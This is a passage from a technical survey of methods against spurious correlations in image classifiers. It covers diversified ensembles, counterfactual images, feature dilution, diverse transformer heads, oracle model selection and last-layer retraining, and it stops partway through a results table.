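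Waterbirds has only two deliberate cues, so a third classifier may have little new to learn. Lee and colleagues found that extra classifiers did help on the four-part collages from the gradient-penalty experiments, where the best score on the house-number part rose from 66.5% with two classifiers to 75.1% with four. Pagliardini and colleagues also found that larger D-BAT ensembles did better on ordinary Waterbirds and Office-Home, but they averaged the models' predictions instead of choosing the best model.

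### Comparison with gradient penalties

The four-part collages allow a fairly direct comparison with the gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues. Each column gives the best classifier's accuracy on one part, as reported by Lee and colleagues.

| Method | Parameters | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty, 16 separate models | 54,304 | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% |
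| Gradient penalty, 16 classifiers with shared layers | 3,904 | 99.7% | 50.8% | 50.3% | 50.2% |
| DivDis, 4 classifiers with shared layers | 3,496 | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |

DivDis matched the 16 separate models on two of the three harder parts with about a fifteenth of the parameters, although it hardly learned the CIFAR-10 part. The gradient penalty still did better with 96 models. When Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height of the collages, sets of up to 16 models trained with the gradient penalty learned only the MNIST digit, while DivDis did about as well as before. Larger images have more pixels, so gradients can differ in more ways without the predictions changing.

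When bird type and background were completely correlated in the Waterbirds training data, two models trained with the gradient penalty reached 33.4% accuracy in the worst group, about the same as an ordinary ensemble (34.8%) and far below DivDis (82.4%). But Lee and colleagues used their own implementation of the penalty, and Teney and colleagues usually trained many more than two models. DivDis also had unlabelled images with all four combinations of bird and background, while the original gradient penalty uses only the training data.

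The later gradient method, with its manifold constraint, uses unlabelled images but reached 82.5% on Camelyon17, compared with 90.4% for DivDis. D-BAT reached 93.1% with unlabelled images from the test hospital and 88.8% with images from another hospital. The gradient method's frozen features may explain part of its disadvantage.

DivDis needs the least compute of the three methods when there are many classifiers, because the classifiers share almost the whole network. D-BAT needs a full network for each model and trains them one after another. A gradient penalty also takes little compute when the classifiers are small and the features are frozen.

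### Generating the images or doing without them

Pagliardini and colleagues tried to construct the disagreement images by slightly changing each training example to make the two models disagree as much as possible. This worked for points in a plane but not for images, because a nearly invisible change is usually enough to make deep networks disagree, without creating any new combination of cues.

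*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) generates the images with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures. The paper develops an idea from *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023). The diffusion model sees only training images in which the cues always match, but some of its pictures combine the cues in new ways if its training stops at the right time. The pictures are poor if training stops too early, and they reproduce the correlation if it continues too long.

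Scimeca and colleagues trained ensembles of 100 ResNet-18 networks with five disagreement losses. Without a disagreement loss, every network relied on the shortcut. The table gives the largest share of networks that avoided the shortcut under any one loss.

| Shortcut | Generated images | Real images with new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of simple shapes | 11% | 16% |
| Ethnicity in portraits | 23% | 38% |
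| Pale skin in portraits | 9% | 14% |

Scimeca and colleagues conclude that generated images are sufficient to remove dependence on shortcuts, but at least 77% of their networks still relied on shortcuts. Turning some networks away from shortcuts also reduced accuracy. On the pale-skin task, the loss that worked best with generated images lowered average accuracy on the original task from 85.7% to 65.0%. They did not test transformers, and no one seems to have tested generated disagreement images on one yet.

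Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, did use a vision transformer, and they replaced the unlabelled images with difficult training images. They weight D-BAT's penalty on image $n$ by

$$\alpha_n = \frac{\ell_n}{\bar\ell^{\,2}},$$

where $\ell_n$ is the ensemble's loss on that image and $\bar\ell$ the average loss in the batch. An image with twice the average loss gets a weight of 1 early in training, when the average is 2, and a weight of 4 later, when the average is 0.5. The models therefore disagree mostly on images that are still difficult once the ensemble has learned the rest. To save computation, each step compares only one random pair of models and trains only the last two layers.

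On ImageNet-A, averaging five such models gave 43.0% accuracy, compared with 39.9% for an ordinary ensemble and 37.9% for a single model. With 50 models, this method reached 50.6% and the ordinary ensemble 38.8%. D-BAT and DivDis, which used unlabelled images from ImageNet-R, reached 37.8% and 36.3% with five models, so neither improved on a single model.

More disagreement did not always produce better models. In a version chosen for its ability to detect corrupted images, the five models gave five different answers for almost every ordinary validation image. At most one of those answers can be right, so the models' average accuracy was no more than about 20%. The method also depends on difficult training images in which the cues conflict, and there are none if the cues are perfectly correlated. The tests on ImageNet variants did not measure reliance on any particular spurious feature.

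*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) blurs training images to create the images used for disagreement training in a Spikformer, a transformer whose units communicate in brief pulses. The aim is to detect unfamiliar satellite images, not to avoid spurious cues. Blurring would probably not help much with spurious cues such as a water background, because the water is still there in a blurred photo of a waterbird.

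## Using many features together instead of choosing among them

Training models to disagree produces several candidates, and someone then has to find out which one relies on the bird. Another option is to keep them all and combine their predictions. A classifier that depends on a single cue fails whenever that cue does. If it uses ten cues and one fails, the other nine may still give the right answer, and nobody needs to know in advance which one will fail. This could explain the modest OOD gain from DiverseViT's penalty when all heads are active.

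### Many small votes

Most research on distribution shift tries to find the robust features and discard the spurious ones. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model can also become more robust by using a larger number of spurious features, provided they differ from one another.

In their example, the task is to recognise dogs, cows and camels. In the training photographs the dogs are black and stand on a floor, the cows are dotted and stand on grass, and the camels are brown and stand on sand. One model relies on the animal's shape and the background, another on its shape and fur. Both then see a brown dog on grass and give these scores:

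| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Averaging the two models gives the right answer even though each is wrong on its own. The contributions from shape keep their full weight in the average because they support the same class in both models, while the misleading contributions are halved because they support different classes.

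Lin and colleagues turn this into a model with three classes and many spurious features. After the shift, each spurious feature still matches the label with probability $1-p$, and otherwise takes the value of a class drawn at random, which may be the right one. We can see how quickly dilution works by giving the robust feature 0.4 of the total score and dividing the other 0.6 equally among $k$ spurious features. With $k=2$ and $p=1$, for example, the classifier is wrong only if both spurious features point to the same wrong class, which has probability $2/9$, so the accuracy is 78%.

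| Spurious features | Accuracy at $p=1$ | Accuracy at $p=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 78% | 94% |
| 5 | 95% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 99% | over 99.9% |

The total weight on spurious features is the same in every row.

Lin and colleagues developed this argument to explain the success of WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of a pretrained CLIP model and a copy fine-tuned on ImageNet. On five shifted versions of ImageNet, the averaged model correctly classified a substantial share of images that both original models got wrong. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, this share was larger than the total gain over the better original model, so the averaged model must also have misclassified some images that the better model got right. Heat maps of the image regions behind each prediction suggested that the two original models used different features and that the averaged model used a wider range.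 Lin and colleagues also built MultiColorMNIST, a dataset of digits with several spurious colours. Individual models relied on different colours, and their ensemble did better than they did after the distribution shift.

### When votes do not cancel

The calculation assumes that no spurious feature dominates. If one of two spurious features has a weight of 0.55 and the other 0.05, the prediction is wrong whenever the first feature is wrong, and accuracy at $p=1$ falls back to 33%. Simplicity bias tends to produce this kind of imbalance, which is why averaging ten networks did not help in Shah and colleagues' experiment.

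An overconfident model can dominate the average in the same way. If we multiply the shape-and-fur model's scores by three, they become 1.2, 0 and 1.8, and the averages become 0.8 for dog, 0.3 for cow and 0.9 for camel. Lin and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model in WiSE-FT was far too confident on shifted images, while the pretrained model was well calibrated. They reduced this imbalance by fine-tuning with softened labels and blended images, which raised average accuracy on the five ImageNet variants by about 1.9 points over ordinary WiSE-FT.

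The features must also fail independently, which is harder to defend for backgrounds. A network may treat waves, reflections, blue tones and a flat horizon as four separate features, but all of them disappear when a duck moves from a lake to a forest. If the five spurious features in the table always changed together, accuracy at $p=1$ would again be 33%. Dilution also doesn't help if the shift reverses the correlations, because every spurious feature then supports a wrong class. With only two classes, they all support the same wrong class and together outweigh the robust feature by 0.6 to 0.4, however many spurious features there are.

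The argument is also limited for two-class tasks such as Waterbirds, MNIST-CIFAR and the hair-colour task in CelebA. If every model gives the wrong class the higher score, so does the average of their scores, because the errors cannot be spread over several wrong classes. Averaging outputs can still help when the models disagree and the correct one is more confident. In a two-class version of the calculation, accuracy is 97% with five independent random features and 50% with one.

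### Joining the features of several networks

Combining predictions helps only if the networks have learned different features. *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions* (Zhang and Bottou, 2022) tested this with networks that differed only in their random seeds. It concatenated the networks' final features and trained a linear classifier on them.

They measure the value of a set of features $\Phi$ by $C_P^*(\Phi)$, the lowest loss that a linear classifier can reach with it on data from distribution $P$. One set adds information to another if joining them lowers this loss:

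$$C_P^*(\Phi_1 \cup \Phi_2) < C_P^*(\Phi_2).$$

If two sets of features are each already the best possible for the training distribution $P$, combining them can't improve predictions on $P$, but it can help on other distributions. For example, when every waterbird is on water, a detector of water and a detector of webbed feet are interchangeable. On photographs that break this correlation, adding the webbed-feet detector helps a great deal.

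Zhang and Bottou trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, then fitted linear classifiers to the networks' features for three other image collections, including iNaturalist, which contains photographs of plants and animals.

| Features from | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 75.6% | 37.9% | 73.2% | 90.6% |
| One network, four times as wide | 375 | 78.5% | 38.7% | 74.8% | 92.1% |
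| Four ResNet-50s trained as one network | 94 | 75.6% | 41.9% | 74.1% | 90.6% |
| Four trained separately | 94 | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% | 93.1% |
| Ten trained separately | 235 | 78.4% | 49.7% | 79.6% | 93.8% |

The wide network and the ten separate ones do equally well on ImageNet, but the separate ones do 11 points better on iNaturalist with fewer parameters. The networks in the third and fourth rows have the same architecture and differ only in whether their four parts were trained together. In joint training, a part gains little by learning a feature if another part already provides the same information, so the whole network learns fewer features.

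A smaller experiment suggests the same cause. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9%. But it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 49.7% to 29.2% when Zhang and Bottou trained a linear classifier on the same features. Weight decay seems to remove features that are redundant for the original task but useful for the next one. Fine-tuning has a similar effect. When Zhang and Bottou fine-tuned the joined networks as a single network, the result did poorly, and they needed a two-stage procedure to keep the benefit.

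These results show that the additional features exist, but the linear classifiers used labelled examples of the new task to learn which ones to rely on. Nothing in the original training images would lead a classifier to favour webbed feet over water. The test collections also contain new classes rather than familiar classes for which a cue has stopped being predictive, so they do not measure reliance on spurious features.

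### Penalising similar representations

Random seeds turn out to be a strong baseline, and Yunis looked for a penalty that would beat them. The most successful one compares how two networks see the relations between images. Let $X$ hold one network's features for a batch of images, one row per image, after subtracting the average row. The table $K = XX^\top$ then contains a similarity score for every pair of images. If $L$ is the same table for a second network, the penalty is the cosine between the two tables, known as linear CKA:

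$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\|K\|\,\|L\|}.$$

Reordering or rotating a network's channels does not change $K$, so a second network cannot lower the penalty by storing the same features in different channels. Yunis trained the networks one after another and, at every step, compared the current network with a randomly chosen earlier one.

The networks were ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and their features were tested by training a linear classifier on them for CIFAR-100. A single network four times as wide reached 25.1% accuracy, an ensemble of networks that differed only in their random seeds reached 29.8%, and an ensemble trained with the penalty reached 35.7%. The penalty added 5.9 points, more than the 4.7 points gained by replacing one wide network with several ordinary ones.

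Whether it would help against a spurious cue is less clear, because the penalty sees only training images. Suppose one network encodes nothing but the background, as +1 for water and −1 for land, and another encodes nothing but the type of bird, in the same way. If the two types are equally common and 95% of birds are on the matching background, the CKA between the networks is

$$(0.95 - 0.05)^2 = 0.81,$$

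and if the correlation is complete it is 1. The penalty would thus push a second network away from the bird almost as strongly as from the background. Real features also describe species, pose and position, which gives the second network other ways to differ. Yunis's image test measured transfer to new classes, so it does not settle the matter.

The same penalty did not help language models. Yunis trained ensembles of six small transformers on simple stories and averaged their predictions on articles from Simple English Wikipedia. The loss was 7.68 when the models differed only in random seed, and between 7.69 and 7.72 with five versions of the penalty. Methods that rewarded different predictions, or gave more weight to words that an earlier model found hard, reached 7.65 to 7.69. The reported spreads were about 0.02, so none of these methods is a clear improvement.

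Yunis then compared the gradients of the prediction loss in different networks. The penalty had made both the representations and these gradients less alike in the image models, but only the representations had changed in the language models. The language models' internal features were apparently arranged differently while the networks still computed much the same function. Yunis suggests that predicting words uses so much of a network's capacity that little is left for a truly different solution.

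### Many prototypes on one set of features

Training several full networks takes a lot of compute, and a single network may already have the features that a better classifier needs. In that case, it is enough to train an ensemble of classifiers on top of that network. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) trains a network in the standard way, then freezes it and replaces its last layer with 15 small classifiers.

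Each classifier has one prototype per class, a learned point in the space of features, and favours the class whose prototype is nearest. For classifier $j$ with prototypes $p_j^{(k)}$,

$$P_j(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\!\big(-D(f(x),\,p_j^{(y)})\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\!\big(-D(f(x),\,p_j^{(k)})\big)} ,$$

where $f(x)$ is the frozen network's output and $D$ is a distance that depends only on the directions of the two vectors. The ensemble averages the probabilities of all 15 classifiers, so nobody has to pick one of them.

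To make the classifiers differ, the method trains each one on its own random subset of images, with equal numbers from every class. It also adds a penalty, the sum of the absolute dot products between prototypes of the same class, which favours prototypes at right angles. As printed, the penalty depends on the prototypes' lengths as well as their directions, so shrinking them would lower it without changing any prediction. However, To and colleagues report that the directions did separate in practice.

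They tested the method on nine datasets, with a ResNet-50 for images and BERT, a language transformer, for text. The table shows the worst-group accuracy of their longer-trained networks on the six datasets for which they report results both with and without group labels. MetaShift contains photos of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, CheXpert contains chest X-rays, and the last two datasets are text.

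| | Standard training | Prototypes, no group labels | Prototypes, group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 77.9% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| CelebA | 66.5% | 84.6% | 90.3% |
| MetaShift | 80.0% | 83.6% | 91.7% |
| CheXpert | 75.6% | 76.8% | 76.0% |
| CivilComments | 69.4% | 68.9% | 70.8% |
| MultiNLI | 66.5% | 70.9% | 75.3% |

The result on Waterbirds is among the best for a ResNet-50, but diversity explains only a small part of it. The prototypes are trained on the validation set, where Waterbirds splits the birds of each type evenly between the two backgrounds. The background therefore doesn't predict the label in the second stage, even without group labels, which probably explains why adding group labels doesn't improve the result. Group labels add almost six points on CelebA, where the validation set presumably has the usual skew.

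To and colleagues compare their ensemble with deep feature reweighting, a simpler method that uses the same data to retrain only a linear last layer. With the less thoroughly trained ResNet-50, reweighting raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 69.1% to 89.0%, while the prototypes reached 91.0%. Increasing the prototypes per class from one to 15 improved worst-group accuracy by a relative 3.7% on average over four datasets, and further prototypes added nothing. In the experiments on diversity, ensembles trained on one fixed subset soon stopped improving as the number of prototypes grew. Random subsets helped, and combining them with the penalty helped most.

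Diversity made the most difference on Living17, which has no deliberate spurious cue. Its test images show kinds of animal that are missing from the training set, such as new breeds or species within a known class. The prototypes reached 63.0% in the worst group, while three conventional ensembles trained on the same features reached 34% to 47%. On Waterbirds, the same ensembles reached 92.1% to 93.7%, close to the prototypes' 94.1%.

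To and colleagues also had ChatGPT describe the images closest to some of the Waterbirds prototypes. It described one prototype's images as gulls standing upright on varied backgrounds, and another's as forest birds in scenes with beaches, water or people. If these descriptions are right, the ensemble combines prototypes that depend on the background with others that depend more on the bird, which is roughly the approach the dilution argument supports.

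The method still needs labelled images that the first stage did not use. To and colleagues also say that they tuned its settings by worst-group accuracy, and they make no exception for the experiments that supposedly use no group labels. They did not test a vision transformer. Ghosal and colleagues' best vision transformer reached 89.3% on Waterbirds after standard training, so the method would probably bring a smaller improvement for that kind of model.

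### Reducing redundancy inside a transformer

In separate work, researchers try to make the parts of a single vision transformer less alike. They mainly aim for higher accuracy on ordinary images, better use of parameters and clearer attention maps, but their methods resemble the diversity penalties used against spurious cues.

In *Vision Transformers with Patch Diversification*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2021) note that the tokens of an image become more similar as they pass through the layers. In a 24-layer DeiT model, the average absolute cosine between two patch tokens exceeded 0.7 by the last layer. To reduce this similarity, they added three terms to the training loss. The first penalises the cosine. The second pulls each final token towards the first-layer token of the same patch and away from those of other patches. The third mixes patches from two images and requires every token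 to predict the label of the image it came from. ImageNet accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.9 points for DeiT models, with the largest gains in the deeper ones, and by 0.1 to 0.3 points for already trained models that were only fine-tuned.

In their measurements, the vectors at different image locations stayed much less alike in a ResNet-50 than in the transformers. Yet Sagawa and colleagues found that ResNet-50 relies heavily on backgrounds in Waterbirds. Distinct vectors for the bird and the water let a classifier tell them apart, but do not determine which one it uses.

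Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Principle of Diversity*, extend the idea to attention maps and weights. Besides penalising similar tokens within and between layers, they push the attention maps of different heads towards right angles. If the columns of $A$ are the flattened maps, one version of this penalty is

$$\|A^\top A - I\|_F^2 ,$$

which is zero when every column has length one and any two are perpendicular. A third group of penalties spreads the directions of the weight vectors evenly. Together they raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.70 to 1.76 points for DeiT and by 0.15 to 0.32 points for Swin.

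Bhattacharyya, Chattopadhyay and Nag, in *DeCAtt* (2023), compare the heads' outputs instead of their attention patterns. For each image, their loss penalises the squared correlation between the outputs of every pair of heads in a layer. They trained small transformers from scratch and applied the loss to the first three of twelve layers. Accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.6 points on CIFAR-10, about 2.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.4 to 3.7 on Oxford Flowers. On Oxford Flowers, accuracy dropped significantly when they applied the loss to more layers.

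At least part of the benefit probably comes from ordinary regularisation, which limits overfitting on small datasets. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 44.2% without any regulariser, 49.2% with the decorrelation loss alone, and 53.6% with only a standard penalty on large weights. When the model already used both that penalty and dropout, adding the decorrelation loss raised accuracy from 55.4% to 57.8%, so it does not merely duplicate their effect.

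The most recent of these methods, *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (Nozawa, Lin and Ng, 2026), makes heads attend to different regions. It builds on DINOv2, which trains a student network to match the output of a teacher network without labels. At each training step, the method draws a random box on the image. The teacher receives only the contents of the box, while the student receives the whole image but keeps only the five heads of its last layer that attend most to the box. Matching the teacher's output trains these heads to represent that region. For a second loss, the teacher receives the image with the box masked out, and the student keeps the heads that attend most to the area outside it.

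With both losses, the attention of individual heads in a ViT-L/16 became more concentrated. Entropy, which is 1 when attention is spread evenly over the image, fell from 0.88 to 0.75 for the average head. The entropy of the heads' combined attention hardly changed, so together they still covered most of the image. The overlap between object outlines taken directly from the attention maps and the true outlines rose from 63.7% to 67.3% on ImageNet and from 58.1% to 60.7% on PASCAL VOC, which has several objects per image. Either loss alone made little difference.

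ImageNet classification accuracy fell slightly, from 82.6% to 81.8% with a linear classifier and from 81.7% to 80.3% when the label came from the most similar training images. Nozawa and colleagues suggest that ImageNet pictures usually show one dominant object near the centre, so there is little to gain from representing their edges. Training also took almost twice as long, about 130 hours instead of 70.

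| | What becomes more different | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Tokens of one image | ImageNet accuracy up 0.1 to 1.9 points |
| Chen and colleagues | Tokens, attention maps and weights | ImageNet accuracy up 0.15 to 1.76 points |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | Outputs of the heads in a layer | Accuracy up 0.7 to 3.7 points on three small datasets |
| Nozawa and colleagues | Regions that heads attend to | Segmentation overlap up 2.6 to 3.6 points, classification down 0.8 to 1.4 |

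The four papers evaluate their models on standard benchmarks, not on images in which a spurious cue stops predicting the label. The closest test is by Nozawa and colleagues, who continued training a released DINOv2 model on ImageNet and tested its segmentation on PASCAL VOC. Segmentation overlap fell from 55.5% to 53.1% with the original loss but was 55.7% with the two new ones. This test changes the dataset but doesn't include a particular cue that misleads the model.

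Higher accuracy on ordinary images cannot replace such a test, because the background usually matches the label in those images and a transformer can improve by learning more about backgrounds. *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification*, a 2026 method, reflects a related concern by defining rich features as both informative and diverse.

### Different attention, same cue

Attention maps do not show what a head takes from the patches it attends to, so they are a poor measure of diversity.

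For example, an image might have four patches, two of water and two of a bird. Each token has two channels, the first for "bird" and the second for "water", so the water patches are $(0,1)$ and the bird patches are $(1,0)$. The table shows four possible heads.

| Head | Attention to the water patches | Attention to the bird patches | Channels it passes on | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | both | (0, 1) |
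| B | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | both | (0, 1) |
| C | ¼, ¼ | ¼, ¼ | bird only | (½, 0) |
| D | ¼, ¼ | ¼, ¼ | water only | (0, ½) |

Heads A and B have perpendicular attention maps, so a penalty on similar maps would be zero for them, even though both detect water. Heads C and D have identical maps and would receive the largest penalty, even though one detects the bird and the other the background. If the heads vote, A and B count the same cue twice, and both are wrong when the bird is on land.

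In deeper layers, the maps are even less informative because a token at the bird's position may already contain a lot of information about the surrounding water.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues compare the heads' outputs instead, which would correctly identify A and B as duplicates. But this comparison has the same weakness as DiverseViT's gradient penalty. If B wrote "water" into a third channel, its output would be perpendicular to A's, just as D's is to C's. Telling these cases apart requires changing the bird and the background separately and seeing which change affects each head's contribution to the label.

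Heads that specialise in regions have the same problem. Nozawa and colleagues suggest that users might adapt a model during use by switching off individual heads, but they have not tested this. A head that covers the left side of the picture would pick up the bird in one photograph and the lake in the next, so switching it off would not consistently remove either cue.

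## Choosing which features to use, and the information this requires

A user has to know which of a transformer's heads are background heads before switching them off, and similarly has to know which model to choose from a collection trained to differ. The training images are not enough to decide this when the bird and the background predict the label equally well. Many of the results so far rely on oracle selection, in which researchers pick the model or head with the highest accuracy on labelled OOD images. A user without such images needs another source of information.

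### The dispute over oracle selection

Teney and colleagues defend oracle selection because it separates training the models from choosing among them. Their diversity penalty is meant to produce at least one good model, and the accuracy of the best model shows whether it did. No selection rule could achieve higher accuracy with the same models. Separating the two steps also lets a user supply, after training, the information needed to choose a model, in whatever form is available.

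Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, take the opposite view. They studied models trained on several kinds of data, such as photographs and cartoons, and tested on a new kind. They argue that choosing a model's settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, so a method without a rule for choosing them "remains incomplete". They ask researchers to clearly label oracle results, in which settings were chosen using test data, and to limit how often they consult that data, since with unlimited access they could train on it.

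To measure the effect of selection, "In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" trained 45,900 networks with nine methods on seven image datasets. Each method had 20 random hyperparameter settings to choose from. Standard training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the new domains when selection used validation images from the training domains, and 68.9% when it used validation images from the new domain (oracle selection). No method beat standard training by more than one percentage point on average under any selection rule.

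Model selection mattered most on Colored MNIST, where the colour of a digit predicts its label in training but the relation changes at test time. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that have the same relation to the label in every training environment, scored 51.8% when the model was selected with ordinary validation images and 70.2% with oracle selection, which uses labelled test images. Standard training scored 52.0% and 58.5%. Invariant risk minimisation had produced a much better model, but a user without labelled test images would have chosen one that did no better than standard training.

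Teney and colleagues reply that researchers rarely publish methods that fail on the test set, so selection on test data happens anyway and oracle selection makes it explicit. This is a fair point about published comparisons, but it doesn't help a user choose a model. In some experiments, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) uses a separate validation environment as a compromise, with a spurious correlation weaker than in the training data but stronger than in the test data. Setting this up still requires knowing what the spurious feature is.

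### The best of many candidates

Oracle scores can also be too high because of luck. Suppose every candidate model has a true accuracy of 80%. On 100 images, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04,$$

or four percentage points. The highest of many such scores will be well above 80%. The table shows roughly what to expect if the candidates make their errors independently.

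| Candidates | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84% | 81% | 80% |
| 64 | 89% | 83% | 81% |
| 144 | 90% | 83% | 81% |

Each layer of the small DiverseViT model has four heads, and ViT-Base has 144 heads in total. Real candidates share many of their errors, which makes the inflation smaller. The winner's expected accuracy on new images is 80% again, for every cell of the table.

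On the activity photographs in BAR, the best of 64 ordinary models scored 2.9 points above their average, and the best of 64 models trained with the diversity penalty scored another 2.2 points higher. Teney and colleagues chose and scored the models on the same images, so part of the 2.9 points is probably luck. Comparing the best model from each set is fairer, but it still favours a method that merely makes accuracy vary more between models. On PACS, the penalty did make OOD accuracy vary much more, producing both better and worse models. Their transfer test on a separate dataset is therefore valuable.

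Nicolicioiu and colleagues chose DiverseViT's best head using validation images and reported its accuracy on a separate test set, so luck in choosing the head should not inflate the 88.0% accuracy they report on Waterbirds.

### A few labelled images

Labelled examples from the target distribution are the most direct source of information, provided they resemble the images the model will later see. Very few can be enough if they break the correlation. Suppose two heads always disagree when the bird and the background conflict, and the bird head is right on 80% of such images. With nine labelled conflict images, the bird head has a 98% chance of getting most of them right.

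Images on which the cues match do not help to distinguish these heads. About 5% of images in the Waterbirds training distribution contain a conflict, so finding nine of them takes about 180 images on average. If the cues always match, no number of images is enough. More labels are also needed when there are many heads or when their accuracies are close. The small number of conflicting images needed here is consistent with Locate-Then-Correct, which needed few mismatched images to find spurious heads in CLIP.

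### Agreement on unlabelled images

Unlabelled target images are easier to collect. On many benchmarks, the OOD accuracy of different models rises in a straight line with their in-distribution accuracy. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when this is true of neural networks, agreement between pairs of models follows almost the same line. Agreement is the share of images to which two models give the same label, so measuring it needs no true labels. We can fit

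$$\text{OOD agreement} = a \times \text{in-distribution agreement} + b$$

to several pairs of models, then use the same $a$ and $b$ to turn a model's in-distribution accuracy into an estimate of its OOD accuracy. Suppose one pair agrees on 90% of images in distribution and 70% out of distribution, and another on 95% and 80%. Then $a = 2$ and $b = -1.1$, so a model with 92% accuracy in distribution should reach about 74% after the shift.

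The estimate is useful for predicting how far accuracy will fall, but much less useful for choosing a model. If the line slopes upwards, a higher in-distribution accuracy always gives a higher estimate, so the method ranks models as an ordinary validation set would. Diverse heads are useful when that ranking fails. In the ordinary transformer trained on Waterbirds, keeping only the best head raised OOD accuracy by 2.3 points and left in-distribution accuracy almost unchanged. Nicolicioiu and colleagues suggest this method as one way to select heads, but did not test it.

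Spurious correlations can also make the estimate wrong. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) warns that agreement-based prediction would "systematically overestimate" performance when they are present, probably because two models that both rely on water agree about a landbird on a lake even though both are wrong. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) gives the Camelyon tissue images as a case where the accuracy line does not hold. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), the usual relation broke down on Colored MNIST when networks had fitted noisy labels completely, but held when training stopped early. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) concludes that neither line holds under every shift.

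Choosing the model that agrees most with the others would not solve the problem either, because it would favour simple cues. On the four-part collages, more of the models trained by Teney and colleagues relied on the simpler parts, such as the handwritten digit, than on the harder ones.

### Inspecting what a model uses

A person who understands the task can also select a model by looking at what each one responds to. Teney and colleagues averaged the input gradients of their collage models over ten images, and the resulting maps clearly showed which part of the collage each model used. They suggest that an expert could select models this way in some applications, but did not test this. The approach requires the cues to be in different places. If a map highlights a whole bird, for example, we cannot tell whether the model uses its shape or its colour.

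Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, developed a measured version of this inspection. A transformer accepts sequences of different lengths, so they could delete a patch's token instead of painting over the patch, which might itself confuse the model. They defined the influence of token $k$ as

$$\Delta_k = \hat y - \hat y_{-k},$$

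where $\hat y$ is the model's confidence in the correct class and $\hat y_{-k}$ its confidence without that token. They then divided the largest influence outside the box that human annotators had drawn around the object by the largest influence inside it. If removing the most important background token costs six points of confidence and removing the most important bird token costs ten, this index is 0.6. A value above 1 means that the most influential patch is outside the box. A second index compares the averages.

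Kang and colleagues tested three ViT-B/16 models on 26,317 ImageNet images that all three classified correctly. The first index averaged 0.35 for DINO, 0.64 for the model pretrained with labels and 0.68 for MAE. Many high values came from watermarks. Others came from small objects such as ping-pong balls, where the model relied on the surroundings, or from bounding boxes that covered only part of the object. A high value is therefore a reason to inspect the image, but it doesn't prove that the model used a spurious feature.

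A low value on ImageNet does not guarantee robustness after fine-tuning either. Benoit and colleagues found that the DINO transformer reached 9.2% worst-group accuracy on the completely correlated version of Waterbirds after standard training, compared with 33.1% for the transformer pretrained with labels.

Deleting one token at a time can also miss a background that fills many patches. If forty patches show water and ten are enough for the model to predict "waterbird", deleting any one of them barely changes the prediction. The method should therefore find a watermark more reliably than a lake. It also needs a box around every object, and it detects a problem without correcting it.

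### Retraining the last layer

All these sources of information can help choose between models or heads. With a balanced set of labelled images, a simpler option is to keep one ordinary network and change how much weight its last layer gives each feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) called this deep feature reweighting in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, and To and colleagues compared their prototypes with it.

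Suppose the last layer receives a bird feature $z_1$ and a background feature $z_2$, each +1 when it indicates a waterbird and −1 when it indicates a landbird. If standard training produces the score $z_1 + 2z_2$, a waterbird on land scores $1 - 2 = -1$, which is wrong. The network has learned the robust feature, $z_1$, but gives it too little weight relative to $z_2$. Changing the weights to 1 and 0 gives a score of 1, which is right.

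Kirichenko and colleagues first trained a network in the standard way, then replaced its last layer with one fitted to equal numbers of images from every group. On Waterbirds, this raised the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy, weighted to the training distribution, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. In the same comparison, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, which needs a group label for every training image, reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA.

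Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey to distinguish the features a network has learned from those it uses. The table shows worst-group accuracy for networks trained on different versions of Waterbirds.

| Training images | Test images with backgrounds | Test images on grey |
|---|---|---|
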